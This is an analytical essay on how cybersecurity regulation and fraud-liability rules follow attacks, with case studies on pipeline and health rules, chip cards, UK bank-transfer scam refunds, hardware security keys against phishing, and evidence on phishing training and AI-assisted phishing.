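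The Coast Guard finalized its cybersecurity rule for ships and ports on 17 January 2025, three days before the change of administration. Two weeks later President Trump signed an order requiring agencies to identify ten existing rules for repeal for each new one. The Congressional Research Service warns that this order could delay or narrow the pending TSA and CISA rules.

### Why rules follow attacks

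Political scientists have studied this timing since the 1980s. John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) describes three things that develop largely independently: problems that officials notice, proposals that specialists work on, and the political mood. Policy changes when the three come together during what Kingdon calls a policy window, which usually closes soon. Advocates therefore prepare proposals in advance and wait for a problem to attach them to.

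An attack can create an opening for new rules. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) defines a focusing event as a sudden, uncommon and harmful event that the public and policymakers learn of at practically the same time. Congress had argued over oil-spill liability for some 14 years before the Exxon Valdez tanker ran aground in Alaska in 1989, and it passed a law 17 months after the spill. Birkland found that the effect of a focusing event depends on whether organized groups are ready to use it. After hurricanes, Congress mostly discussed relief because few groups were pressing for prevention.

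Pipelines fit this account well. GAO had documented the weaknesses, and energy regulators had been calling for mandatory standards. TSA also had the legal power to act alone, so it needed the window to stay open for only three weeks. HHS had to publish a proposal, collect comments and answer them. The proposal alone took ten months, and a new administration with a different view of regulation took office 24 days later. The Change Healthcare breach affected far more people than the pipeline attack, so the size of the harm did not decide which rule got through.

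The theory is easier to apply to events that led to new rules than to the many that didn't. In 2015 the health insurer Anthem disclosed the theft of nearly 79 million people's records. HHS eventually collected a $16 million settlement but did not rewrite its security rule. One plausible reason is that data theft causes little visible disruption, whereas Colonial's customers saw empty fuel pumps and Change's customers stopped getting paid.

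Agencies also need figures on past harm to justify a rule, because American presidents since 1981 have required them to weigh the costs of major rules against their benefits. HHS calculated that its proposal would pay for itself if it reduced the number of people affected by breaches by 7% to 16%, or reduced the cost per person by an equivalent $35 to $82. Those figures imply a cost of about $500 for each person affected. In 2023 large health breaches affected 167 million people, so the harm came to roughly $84 billion, and a rule costing $9 billion in its first year would have needed to prevent about 11% of it. In 2018 breaches affected only about 15 million people and caused some $7.6 billion in harm, so the same rule could not have recovered its first-year cost even by preventing every breach.

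An analyst in 2018 could have included a forecast of rising attacks, but opponents would have called it speculation. Like a manager's reliance on base rates, the calculation justifies a defense only after losses have grown. Some AI developers try to avoid this by requiring stronger safeguards once a model reaches a capability threshold, which tests can detect before anyone is harmed.

Officials also tend to write rules against the attack they have just seen. TSA's directives stress separating office computers from industrial controls, and Colonial had stopped its pipeline for fear that the infection would spread from one to the other. The health proposal would require organizations to install patches for critical flaws within 15 days. That deadline would have been demanding a few years ago, but AI can now help attackers exploit a published flaw within hours. A rule that takes three years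 to finish may therefore be too lenient for current attacks.

### Evidence that such rules work

The best-studied American security laws, which require companies to tell people when their data has been stolen, also followed incidents. California passed the first in 2002, after an intruder got into the payroll records of about 265,000 state employees. In 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint, complying with that law, admitted that it had sold personal records to criminals posing as customers. More than 30 states had notification laws by the end of 2006.

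Because states passed breach disclosure laws at different times, Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti could compare identity theft in states that had just passed a law with that in states that had not. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), which used complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009, they found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. In an early version of the study, with data only up to 2006, they had found no statistically significant effect.

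A 6% reduction is modest but worthwhile for an inexpensive law. The true effect could be larger, because people who receive a breach notice may check their accounts and report thefts they would otherwise have missed. But these laws require disclosure and let companies choose their own safeguards, so the result only indirectly supports rules that require MFA. Kwon and Johnson's hospital research offers such rules only mixed support.

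Enforcement can also come late. HHS can penalize weak security under the 2003 rule, but it often opens an investigation only after a breach. In June, for example, HHS (2026) announced a settlement with the employee benefit plans of the retailer Spencer Gifts after a ransomware investigation. If an agency waits for an incident before enforcing a rule, organizations can still be slow to strengthen their defenses, even when the rule was written early.

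### The case for waiting

A regulator who acts before the harm may require the wrong thing. In the early 2000s the US National Institute of Standards and Technology advised that passwords should mix letters, digits and symbols and change regularly. Many organizations made this compulsory. People responded by adding a digit to the end and raising it by one each time, and in 2017 the institute reversed its advice. Companies whose contracts or auditors required the old practice had to continue it for longer. An MFA rule could have a similar flaw, since one that accepts any second proof would accept text-message codes, which a fake website can pass on.

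Vague wording can keep a rule from going out of date, but it can also leave people unsure how to comply. The health proposal would require passwords that follow "current authoritative source recommendations" and encryption that meets prevailing standards, without naming a source for either. In the EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026), the makers of electronic health records object that nobody can tell which recommendations count. Naming the sources would fix this, but the rule would go out of date sooner. Regular revision is a possible compromise. TSA revised its directives every year after seeing what operators could manage, but it could do so only because emergency orders avoid the slow process for changing ordinary rules.

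Small organizations have the strongest complaint, because the health rule covers dental practices with a handful of staff as well as national insurers, and a yearly simulated attack costs a small clinic a far larger share of its income. Change Healthcare belonged to one of the richest companies in the country, so its failure is weak evidence that small clinics need the same tests. But Hastings and Sethumadhavan's simulation suggests that gangs can use money from attacks on weak firms to fund attacks on strong ones. A sensible rule might exempt small clinics from the expensive tests and still require MFA, which costs them very little. TSA made a similar choice when it regulated 100 pipeline operators and left out about 2,100.

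Delaying security rules turned out badly for water utilities. In March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to check cybersecurity when they inspected public water systems. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, joined by utility associations, arguing that the agency had skipped public comment and that small systems could not afford the requirement. A court suspended it, and the agency withdrew it that October. In 2026 attackers hit hundreds of water systems in at least 12 states, according to *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026). Many of the affected devices had default passwords or none and were connected to the internet when they should not have been, problems that a basic inspection would probably have found.

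Greig reports that an industry coalition responded in October by calling for binding security rules, citing the water attacks as its main warning. Its proposed rules would cover equipment owned by federal agencies, which rely on more than 8,000 buildings, but would not cover the water utilities.

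## Card fraud and bank-transfer scams, and who bears the loss

TSA and HHS tried to make organizations safer by requiring specific safeguards. A rule-maker can also let firms choose their safeguards and change who pays when an attack succeeds. A liability shift moves a loss to the party that failed to adopt a given defense, which raises s, the share of the loss borne by whoever can buy the safeguard. Card networks did this with cloned cards. Britain has gone further with bank transfers. Since October 2024, its banks have had to refund most scam victims even if the banks' own security was good.

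### Chip cards in Britain

A magnetic stripe holds the same data for every payment, so anyone who copies it can make a working clone. A chip calculates a new code for each payment from a secret key that never leaves the card. French banks had moved to chip cards by the early 1990s, and the big card networks published a common international standard for them in 1996.

Most countries took much longer, partly because the costs and benefits fell on different firms. Banks usually bore the loss when a criminal used a cloned card in a shop, while shops had to pay for the new readers. A bank also gained little by issuing chip cards that no shop could read. British banks and retailers agreed on a joint program that cost them about £1.1 billion, and they tried it out in Northampton in 2003. From 1 January 2005, if a criminal used a clone of a chip card in a shop without a chip reader, the shop or its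 bank bore the loss.

APACS, then the British banks' payments association, tracked fraud on British cards. The columns overlap because some online fraud also took place abroad.

| Year | In British shops | Online, phone and mail order | Abroad | All card fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | £219m | £151m | £93m | £505m |
| 2006 | £72m | £213m | £117m | £427m |
| 2008 | £98m | £328m | £230m | £610m |

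Fraud in shops fell by two-thirds in two years, but by 2008 total card fraud was higher than before the shift. According to Böhme and Moore, the banks correctly forecast that they would lose less to lost and stolen cards at home, but did not foresee how fast criminals would adapt. Criminals kept copying the stripes of British cards and used the clones at foreign cash machines that didn't check the chip. Losses on remote purchases also rose far above the banks' forecasts, and many banks responded by giving customers small devices that checked their PIN for online payments. This was one of the patterns the weakest-link model was built to explain.

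Displacement accounts for only part of the growth in online fraud. By APACS's figures, the value of online shopping rose almost twelvefold between 2000 and 2008, while fraud on remote purchases rose about four and a half times. Much of that fraud would have occurred anyway as spending moved online, and the amount of fraud per pound spent there was falling.

The fraud abroad declined once other countries adopted chips. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the trade association that succeeded APACS, credits chips for the fall in counterfeit fraud losses from about £170 million in 2008 to £4.7 million in 2025. British banks therefore depended on decisions in countries that had yet to upgrade, the largest of which was the United States.

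Remote purchase fraud has been harder to reduce. It cost £432 million in 2016 and £424 million in 2025, while the number of cases more than doubled and the average loss per case fell from £300 to £132. Banks now send customers a one-time code to approve many online purchases, but criminals persuade customers to reveal it.

### The American date and the Target breach

American banks had a reasonable excuse for being slow to adopt chip cards. Phone connections were cheap, so American shops could check each payment with the card's issuer as it happened, which caught some of the fraud that chips were meant to stop elsewhere. Switching was also expensive. The research company Javelin estimated in 2011 that it would cost $8.6 billion, mostly for shops' card readers, and retailers later put their own bill above $30 billion.

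In August 2011 Visa announced that from 1 October 2015 the loss from a cloned chip card would fall on the shop's side if the shop couldn't read chips. Suppose a chip reader costs a shop $120 a year over its life. Before the change, a shop with $1,000 of counterfeit purchases a year would have saved nothing by buying one, because the bank paid. Afterwards it would save most of the $1,000. For a florist with $50 of counterfeit purchases a year, the reader would still cost more than it saved.

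Between 27 November and 15 December 2013, criminals copied about 40 million card numbers from Target's tills. Chips would have made the stolen data useless for cloning cards to use in shops with chip readers, though they would not have kept the intruders out. Target had issued chip cards about ten years earlier but dropped them because too few other firms had adopted them. By 2013 it was planning to try again, probably because of the 2015 liability shift, and the breach only sped up that plan.

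Other evidence also suggests that the date of the liability shift was the main reason for the switch to chip cards. Britain switched without any breach as famous as Target's. If fear of a similar breach had been the main driver, American shops would have bought chip readers in 2014, but most waited until they were liable for the losses. Visa counted only 392,000 locations that accepted chip cards when the shift took effect in 2015, and about 2.7 million at the end of 2017. Banks moved at a similar pace, with chips on about 7% of American cards at the end of 2014, 26% a year later and 52% at the end of 2016.

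The breach may still have kept the date from being postponed. In 2013 a dispute over how to route debit card payments was holding up debit cards with chips, and a postponement looked plausible. After the breach, Congress held hearings, and in October 2014 President Obama ordered chips for the government's own payment cards. Card networks would have found it awkward to grant more time in those months. If so, the breach mattered mainly because the date was already set.

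Fraud then shifted from in-person to remote payments, as it had in Britain. Visa reported that counterfeit fraud at shops that had upgraded fell 87% between September 2015 and March 2019. According to the Federal Reserve, in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, but remote fraud rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion, so total card fraud increased.

### Scams in which the customer sends the money

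In an authorized push payment (APP) scam, a criminal persuades people to send the money themselves. A caller may pose as their bank or use a relative's cloned voice, or an online seller may take payment for a car that doesn't exist. Because the customer approves the payment, passwords and card chips don't prevent the scam. British transfers arrive within seconds, usually in a money mule's account. The law required banks to refund payments that customers had not authorized, but it gave APP scam victims no such right.

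In September 2016 the consumer group Which? used its legal power to make a "super-complaint" to ask the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) to act. In December the PSR replied that banks could do more, but that the evidence was too thin to justify making them liable. It asked the industry to collect better figures. In 2017, the first full year of data, losses were £236 million, of which banks had returned about a quarter.

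Several large banks signed a voluntary code in May 2019, promising to refund scammed customers who had taken reasonable care. TSB stayed outside the code and promised refunds on its own terms that spring. From 2020 the largest banks also used a service called Confirmation of Payee to check whether the name a customer typed matched the name on the receiving account. By 2022 the code covered around 90% of the relevant transactions, but customers' protection still depended on where they banked. In 2023 the code's members refunded 68% of their customers' losses, while firms outside it, excluding TSB, refunded 17%.

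Parliament removed a legal obstacle to compulsory refunds in 2023, and the PSR's rule took effect on 7 October 2024. Banks and other payment firms must refund consumers, very small businesses and charities up to £85,000 per claim, normally within five working days. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. Firms can deduct up to £100 and refuse customers who were grossly careless, unless the customer was vulnerable. The rule does not cover international payments, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges or most transfers between a person's own accounts.

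The yearly totals come from UK Finance, except those for 2026, which come from Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). The totals include large companies and international payments, which the rule does not cover.

| Period | Lost to APP scams | Returned to victims | Share returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | £421m | £175m | 42% |
| 2021 | £583m | £258m | 44% |
| 2022 | £485m | £286m | 59% |
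| 2023 | £460m | £287m | 62% |
| 2024 | £484m | £272m | 56% |
| 2025 | £576m | £354m | 61% |
| January to June 2026 | £316m | £206m | 65% |

The table alone suggests that the rule raised refunds slightly and did nothing to stop scams. PSR (2026) reports a much higher refund rate, with victims getting back £316 million, or 88% of the money, in the first 18 months. That percentage excludes claims that banks judged to be outside the rule, so it mainly shows that banks obey the rule when they agree it applies.

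### Did the rule reduce scams?

The newest official evaluation, Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), reaches a more favorable conclusion than the table. The PSR commissioned the evaluation, which covers the first year of the rule. Frontier collected monthly data from 23 payment firms, surveyed them and held 25 interviews. It estimates that the value of scams sent over Faster Payments, the main British transfer system, was 21% lower than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. Over the same period, the share of losses that firms refunded rose from 54% to 65%.

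UK Finance shows losses rising by 19% in 2025 because it counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, whereas Frontier counts it on the day the victim paid. Victims of fake investments can take a long time to notice, about 18 months on average in one set of 594 cases, so many of the claims that banks closed in 2025 were for payments made before the rule. When Frontier counted its own data in a similar way and left out investment scams, the two sources broadly agreed.

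This explanation is becoming harder to rely on. The rule began in the second half of 2024, eighteen months before the first half of 2026. If losses from investment scams stay high through 2027, most of them will date from after the rule. Cases also rose by 25% in the first half of 2026, and about 69% of them were purchase scams, which victims tend to notice soon after the goods fail to arrive. Frontier had already seen the number of scam payments, mostly small ones, climb in the spring and summer of 2025.

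Scams might have grown even faster without the rule. BioCatch, which sells fraud-detection software, counted 62% more scam attempts in 2025 at nine British financial institutions. The rule applied to all firms on the same day, so there are no firms without it to compare against. The law also changed that October to let banks hold suspicious payments for up to three more days, which may account for some of the fall.

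Frontier's best evidence comes from differences between firms. Before the rule, a firm whose customers' accounts received stolen money generally paid nothing towards refunds, but the rule made it pay half. The five firms with the highest rates of incoming scam money cut them by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest cut theirs by 23% at most. Chance would explain some of that gap, because a firm with an unusually bad year tends to have a better one next. But the interviews also suggest that the rule had an effect. One firm outside the old code called the rule "the main driver behind the investment" in new controls, which followed a review led by its chief executive. Firms that had signed the code more often said the rule sped up work they had already planned, as the breach did at Target.

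In October 2023, the PSR also began publishing each large bank's record on scams and refunds. Firms used the figures to compare themselves with rivals, but Frontier found little sign that publication changed what they did and no clear evidence that customers left the worst performers.

The 50:50 split can discourage banks from paying for worthwhile checks. Suppose a check costs a bank £600 for every £1,000 scam it stops. The country gains from the check, but a bank that bears only half the loss saves £500 and so loses money on it. A bank that used to refund its customers in full may now have less reason to stop outgoing scams, though it has more reason to look for money mules among its own customers. Charging one bank for the whole loss, however, would leave the other with no financial reason to help.

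Frontier estimates that firms spend £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration because of the policies. Subtracting that from the £73 million fall in scams leaves a gain of £17 million to £29 million. The gain depends on how much fraud moved elsewhere. Losses on international scams, which the rule does not cover, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the rule caused all of that rise, and if scams that victims have yet to report fell as much as the others, the result is between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. Scams that sent money to cryptocurrency exchanges also grew, from roughly £59 million to £153 million, but they had been climbing since early 2023, before the PSR settled the rule.

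Criminals also changed the stories they told victims. In 2020, more than half of losses came from scams in which victims thought they were paying someone they knew of, such as their solicitor or their bank. By 2025, that share had fallen below a quarter. Losses from investment, purchase, romance and advance-fee scams rose by 35% in 2025 to £437 million. A name check can expose an impostor, but it doesn't protect victims who trust the person they are paying.

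### What the banks object to

Before the rule began, payment firms warned that guaranteed refunds would make customers careless and attract false claims. So far there is little evidence of either in the data. Banks rejected 3% of claims for lack of caution in the first 18 months, and 2% in early 2026. By Frontier's count, they rejected about 0.5% of claims by value because the customer had invented the scam.

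Low rejection rates are weak evidence that refunds haven't made customers careless. Banks told Frontier that carelessness is hard to prove, and a few suspect that more claims are false than they can show. The rates also depend on how strict each bank is, since one firm rejected more than a quarter of its claims for lack of caution and others rejected none. A January 2025 survey is better evidence. Only 24% of consumers knew the rule existed, and people cannot have become careless because of a refund they hadn't heard of. That could change as more people hear about it.

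Banks also complain that the companies through which criminals find victims pay nothing, which UK Finance's members call an asymmetry of liability. According to UK Finance, 66% of scams in 2025 began online and another 17% by phone or text message. But online scams accounted for only 32% of the losses, and banks could not say where the scams behind another 24% began. The data also depend on victims' memories, and UK Finance has an interest in sharing the bill. Still, 32% of the losses is a large share for an industry that doesn't have to refund any of it.

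Platforms can also help prevent scams. In a trial with one major platform, banks shared what they knew about scams and the platform detected 30% more fraudulent advertisements. A platform can remove an advertisement before anyone responds, whereas a bank usually first hears of a scam when a customer who already believes it tries to pay. Which?, whose complaint was about the banks, wrote to the government jointly with UK Finance in 2025 to ask that technology and telecoms companies do more.

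### Singapore and Australia

In mid-2026, Britain was still the only country that required refunds for bank-transfer scams, according to Seers of Reuters. Singapore and Australia spread the duties more widely but promise victims less.

Singapore's rules followed an attack on customers of OCBC, one of its largest banks. In December 2021, criminals sent text messages that seemed to come from the bank, and about 790 customers lost S$13.7 million, which OCBC refunded. Within weeks of the attack, the authorities told banks to remove links from text messages to customers and to delay activating new security tokens. The Shared Responsibility Framework, which made such measures the basis for deciding who bears the loss, took effect in December 2024.

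Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework gives banks duties such as imposing a 12-hour wait after a customer activates a new security token, sending alerts for outgoing payments and providing a way to freeze an account at any hour. Telecoms companies have to block text messages from unapproved senders and filter out known malicious links. If the bank has failed in a duty, it bears the whole loss. If the bank met its duties but the telecoms company didn't, the telecoms company pays. If both complied, the customer bears the loss.

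With a fixed list, firms know exactly what to buy, but a bank that has installed every item has no financial reason to do more, even if it expects a new kind of scam. A British bank pays regardless of which defenses it has installed, so it has reason to keep looking for better ones. Singapore's framework also covers only phishing, in which criminals use stolen credentials to take the money themselves. It excludes fake investments and other scams in which the customer sends the payment, although these make up much of the S$1.1 billion that people in Singapore lost to scams in 2024. It also excludes online platforms, which Singapore regulates under a separate law on online crime. In September 2025 it used that law to order Meta to act against scammers impersonating officials on Facebook or face a fine of up to S$1 million.

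Australia passed its Scams Prevention Framework in February 2025. The law lets the government require banks, telecoms companies and digital platforms to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, with penalties of about A$50 million or more. The detailed duties depend on codes for each industry. Victims have no automatic right to a refund and can claim compensation only from a company that failed in its duties. *Australia lags behind on scam victim reimbursement*, an opinion piece in Independent Australia, argues that many victims will still bear the loss. In 2023, the regulator ASIC found that the four largest banks compensated customers for only 2% to 5% of scam losses.

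Australia's experience also complicates the case for making banks pay. Reported scam losses fell by about a quarter in 2024, to A$2 billion, before the new law existed. The government had opened a National Anti-Scam Centre in 2023, and the banks had promised a joint set of controls that November. The threat of legislation probably helped, but the banks acted without having to refund victims. But they only began to roll out an industry-wide name check in 2025, five years after Britain's largest banks did.

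### When moving the loss brings a defense forward

Making a party pay for fraud speeds up a defense only if that party can do something about the loss. A Florida grocery company sued the American card networks in 2016 because it was paying for disputed charges while it waited for the industry to certify chip readers it had already bought. Those charges had risen to 88, from four in the same months a year earlier, but the company could not move any faster. Visa limited such charges that June. British banks that receive stolen money can do more to prevent losses, because they decide who may open an account and can freeze one.

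A liability shift also reduces fraud only if firms have an effective defense to adopt. Chip readers had been on sale for years before either shift. British payment firms could buy monitoring software, and 12 of the 23 in Frontier's data used outside suppliers. Nobody sells an equally good defense against scams in which a customer trusts a fake investment adviser and ignores every warning. For those scams, the British rule works mainly as compulsory insurance, and the coverage is incomplete. Victims of investment scams got back 48% of their money in 2025.

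A firm also needs to know, and believe, the date when it will start bearing fraud losses. The PSR published its final policy in December 2023, and the number of scam payments was already falling before the rule took effect ten months later. American fuel stations had a less reliable date. Replacing a pump's card reader is expensive, so Visa gave stations until October 2017, then postponed the date to 2020 and again to April 2021. An owner who met the first deadline would have paid for the equipment three and a half years before becoming liable, so after one postponement a sensible owner might well have waited for another.

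Regulators can still be slow to shift liability. The PSR declined to make banks liable in 2016 because it lacked figures, and victims waited eight years for a compulsory refund rule while mounting losses provided those figures. Publishing the banks' records did little until the banks also had to pay. A similar delay may be starting for online platforms. The PSR's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a report on the platforms and services that scammers use most for December 2026, and a decision on changes to the refund rule for May 2027.

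## Phishing, and one campaign that met two levels of defense

British banks cannot buy a reliable defense against a customer who trusts a fake investment adviser. But employers can protect their staff from fake login pages almost completely with hardware security keys, which cost about $20 each in 2018. In the summer of 2022, attackers sent very similar text messages to the staff of two American technology companies, Cloudflare and Twilio. Cloudflare, which protects websites and speeds them up, had given every employee a key, but Twilio, which sends messages and places calls for other businesses, had not.

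On 20 July, at least 76 Cloudflare employees received a text within one minute. It linked to a copy of the company's login page, at a web address the attacker had registered less than 40 minutes earlier. Three employees entered their passwords. According to Cloudflare (2022), the page sent each password to the attacker and was also built to ask for a one-time code, which Cloudflare did not use. The attacker entered correct passwords but could not log in, according to the company's logs, because each login also required the employee's physical key. Security staff blocked the fake address on company devices within about three minutes of the first text, and the hosting provider took the page down half an hour later.

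At Twilio, some employees also entered their passwords, and the attackers used them to reach internal tools until 9 August. Twilio's *Incident Report* (2022) lists 209 affected customers out of more than 270,000, and 93 affected users of Authy, its app for generating one-time codes. Much of the harm fell on people who had no say in how Twilio's staff logged in. The messaging service Signal used Twilio to verify phone numbers, and the breach affected about 1,900 Signal users, according to a report carried by the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind the security key standard.

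Both accounts come from the companies themselves, and Cloudflare's post advertises its products. The comparison is also imperfect because Twilio's staff received hundreds of texts over a longer period. But the blocked logins are strong evidence that the keys made the difference, because the attacker had everything else needed to get in. Cloudflare thought the attack would have breached most organizations. The security company Group-IB later counted nearly 10,000 stolen accounts at more than 130 organizations in the wider campaign.

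### Why a typed code fails and a key does not

A fake page can pass an employee's one-time code on to the real website because the code isn't tied to the site where it was typed. The real website accepts the code from anyone who also has the password until it expires, typically within a minute or so.

A security key gives the employee nothing to type. When the employee registers it with a website, the key creates two linked numbers, keeps the private one and gives the website the public one. At each login the website sends a random challenge, which the browser passes to the key along with the address of the open page. The key signs the challenge with its private number only if the address matches the one it registered, and the website checks the signature with the public number. On an imitation page the address is wrong, so the key won't sign, however convincing the page looks. A passkey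 works the same way, but the private number is usually stored on a phone or computer, and the user unlocks it with a fingerprint, face or PIN.

*Security Keys*, by Lang, Czeskis and colleagues, describes this design, which they developed at Google. They also disagree with a 2012 comparison of login methods, co-written by Cormac Herley, that rated one-time codes as resistant to phishing because it assumed attackers would struggle to relay a code in real time. That assumption was reasonable by Herley's logic, since a relay took work for every victim. Lang and his colleagues lowered the rating after researchers documented a phishing campaign from Iran in 2015 that had beaten such codes. By 2022, the fake page forwarded the password automatically.

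Security keys protect little beyond the login. In November 2023, an intruder got into Cloudflare's internal wiki and source code using credentials for automated accounts. Attackers had stolen the credentials from Okta, Cloudflare's login provider, and Cloudflare had failed to replace them.

### The incidents behind the early adopters

In January 2010, Google disclosed that attackers had stolen intellectual property in an intrusion from China. The attackers had also targeted at least 20 other organizations, according to *9 Years After* (Ellis, 2019). Walker (2022), Google's president of global affairs, said the attack showed that the company had been "doing cybersecurity wrong" by defending the edge of its network but trusting anyone inside it. Google then redesigned its internal security.

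Walker does not mention security keys. The link comes from Yubico's *Google defends against account takeovers and reduces IT costs*, which says that Google found no login product that could prevent such attacks and developed one with Yubico. Yubico sells the keys and so benefits from this story, and the introduction to Google's own paper cites later account thefts instead. But the timing fits, and a company that had just lost trade secrets had good reason to spend years on a new kind of login.

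Google gave security keys to more than 50,000 employees, about two each. During the period Lang and colleagues studied, 3% of logins with one-time codes failed, and none with keys did. Google's support staff estimated that the switch saved them thousands of hours a year. Google made keys compulsory in early 2017, and KrebsOnSecurity (2018), a security news site, reported that nobody had successfully phished the work account of any of Google's more than 85,000 employees since. Google supplied that figure itself and had no comparison group, and, as Lang and colleagues admit, the security benefit consists of incidents that did not happen. Cloudflare's record is better evidence because it shows logins that were blocked.

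Cloudflare moved earlier relative to its own losses, but slowly. In its account of the rollout, Cloudflare says that by 2018 it had seen tools for phishing one-time codes and wanted to replace the codes. It handed out keys at a company event late that year, but employees could still use codes because some applications did not work with the keys. On 29 July 2020 the company began to require keys for one internal service, and their use rose sharply over the next two months. In February 2021, employees reported phone calls from someone pretending to work in the IT department. Cloudflare then switched off every other second factor, more than two years after it had issued the keys and 17 months before the texts arrived.

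The callers had not harmed Cloudflare, so by that measure its defense came early. But the company had seen others harmed. In July 2020, phone phishers tricked Twitter employees and took over famous people's accounts, though Cloudflare does not give this as a reason for its defense. The following month, KrebsOnSecurity described criminals selling a service that combined phone calls with fake login pages to break into company networks.

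Twilio had the same public warnings, and a June incident gave it a warning of its own. On 29 June 2022 a caller persuaded an employee to reveal login details, and an intruder saw some customers' contact information. Twilio ended the access within 12 hours. The phishing texts began about two weeks later, too soon for Twilio to have supplied the whole company with security keys. Its first response to the August breach included more compulsory training, while it examined "additional technical precautions". By late October it reported that it was distributing keys to all employees.

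Neither of Cloudflare's accounts gives the cost of its keys. At $50 to $100 each, two keys for each of roughly 3,000 employees would cost $300,000 to $600,000. Moving thousands of applications and servers to a system that could require the keys was probably more expensive. But Cloudflare sells that system, so the work also improved and advertised a product. Google, too, was helping to create a standard that it could offer to its customers. A hospital or a retailer would get only the protection. Cloudflare acknowledges customers' complaint that keys can be costly and hard to install in *Making hardware keys accessible* (2022), a brochure for discounted keys that followed the attack.

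That complaint was more justified in the early years. Google's customers could use security keys from October 2014, but in mid-2018 only a handful of well-known sites accepted them and Microsoft's browser did not yet support them. A company with a mixture of software could reasonably have started in 2019. Counting from 2019 instead of 2014, Twilio was about three years late rather than eight.

### What most institutions bought

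Most employers have tried to teach staff to recognize phishing. The American health department recommends that medium and large healthcare organizations train their staff every year and send them fake phishing emails every month. An employee who clicks the link in a fake email usually sees a page of advice.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial of this method at UC San Diego Health. The trial covered 19,789 employees and eight monthly rounds of emails in 2023. The hospital group randomly assigned employees to one of four kinds of training or to a control group, whose members saw only an error page when they clicked. On average, the trained groups' failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. The annual course made no measurable difference. Employees who had completed it in the past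 month clicked about as often as those who were overdue.

Whether employees clicked depended far more on the email's wording than on the training. A message about resetting an Outlook password fooled 1.8% of recipients, while one about a vacation policy change fooled 30.8%. By the end of the trial, 56% of employees had clicked at least once. The training reached few people because only those who clicked received it, and more than half of the visits to the training pages ended within ten seconds.

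Employees who completed interactive training were 19% less likely to click on a later email. The researchers can't tell whether the training caused this or whether careful people were more likely to finish it. The trial also did not measure whether employees entered a password, which is more serious than clicking.

Even a larger gain would leave an organization exposed, because an attacker may need only one employee to make a mistake. At Cloudflare, three of the 76 known recipients (4%) entered a password. If each of 76 employees has a 4% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one will is about 95%. Lowering each employee's chance by 1.7 percentage points, a generous reading of the trial, would still leave an 83% chance that at least one enters a password.

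Results from other studies differ on the size and even the direction of training's effect. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain et al., 2021) followed 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that those who received training clicked more often than those who did not. A follow-up by the same group, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), found a small benefit from training, but emails that only warned of consequences worked equally well, so the benefit may come more from the reminder than from the lesson. It also found that training could make employees overconfident.

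*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), however, reports that continuous training cut susceptibility by 52% within six to eight months. That figure is a decline over time, which can also occur if the emails become easier to spot or staff are away. In the same study, susceptibility dipped in the summer, when about a quarter of employees were on leave in any week. The San Diego trial avoids this problem because its control group received the same emails in the same months, so I give it more weight.

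### Why training survives poor results

An organization can easily prove that it has trained its staff. On average, 83.7% of the San Diego employees were up to date with their annual course, which an auditor can check in minutes. Ho and colleagues note that organizations buy training partly to satisfy regulators and insurers. Even when insurers began to insist on MFA in 2021, a typed code was generally enough to meet the requirement.

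Managers can also improve the click rate without making anyone safer. A security team that sends the vacation email in January and the password email in December can report a fall from about 31% to 2%. Managers have no similar figure to report for keys, whose benefit is invisible, while the trouble they cause is obvious because some employees lose them and some old applications stop working. Keys also expose managers to more blame. If a trained employee falls for a phishing email, the mistake looks like the employee's, but if new keys lock doctors out of their records, the manager who chose them has to answer for it.

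Training also looks cheaper than it is, because its cost is spread across every department's payroll, whereas security keys appear as a single large item in the security budget. For an employee who costs $40 an hour, one hour of training costs as much as two basic keys, and the employer pays for it every year.

Some of the reluctance is sensible. Hospital staff share computers and move between them all day, which makes any new login step harder to introduce than at a software company. Security keys also don't protect against an email that asks an accountant to change a supplier's bank details. Training people to report suspicious messages may help more than training them not to click. Cloudflare's staff began reporting the texts within about a minute, which let the security team warn everyone else. The company encourages reports even though more than 90% are false alarms, and it did not reprimand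 the three employees who had entered their passwords.

### What AI changed

Early experiments tested whether a language model could write phishing emails as persuasive as a person's. In 2023, IBM's security researchers sent two emails to employees of a healthcare company. Specialists spent about 16 hours on one, and 14% of recipients clicked. ChatGPT produced the other in five minutes, and 11% clicked. In 2024, Fredrik Heiding and colleagues divided 101 volunteers into four groups. Emails that an AI researched and wrote on its own drew clicks from 54% of one group. Emails by human experts also drew clicks from 54% of another, and ordinary spam drew clicks from 12% of a third. The models tested are long outdated, and although the experiments showed what criminals could do with AI, they didn't measure how criminals were using it.

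Early evidence from real attacks was indirect. In August 2025, Microsoft blocked a small campaign aimed mainly at American organizations. It concluded that a language model had probably written the code in the attachment, because the code was wordy and overcomplicated.

AI's role was clearer in EvilTokens, a service that appeared in February 2026 and sold AI as a feature. *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of ‘Eviltokens’ AI-chatbot for cybercriminals* (Greig, 2026) reports that criminals paid $1,500 to join and $500 a month. Six months cost $4,500, which a single diverted invoice could cover. The AI helped write the messages, but it was probably more useful after the break-in, when it searched the compromised accounts for people in finance or senior management and analyzed their inboxes for ways to make money. Microsoft said that it helped customers "decide who to target, who to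 impersonate", according to *Microsoft takes down ‘EvilTokens’ hacker service that used AI* (Woollacott, 2026). Herley had argued that the labor of finding worthwhile victims protected most people, but EvilTokens included that labor in its subscription.

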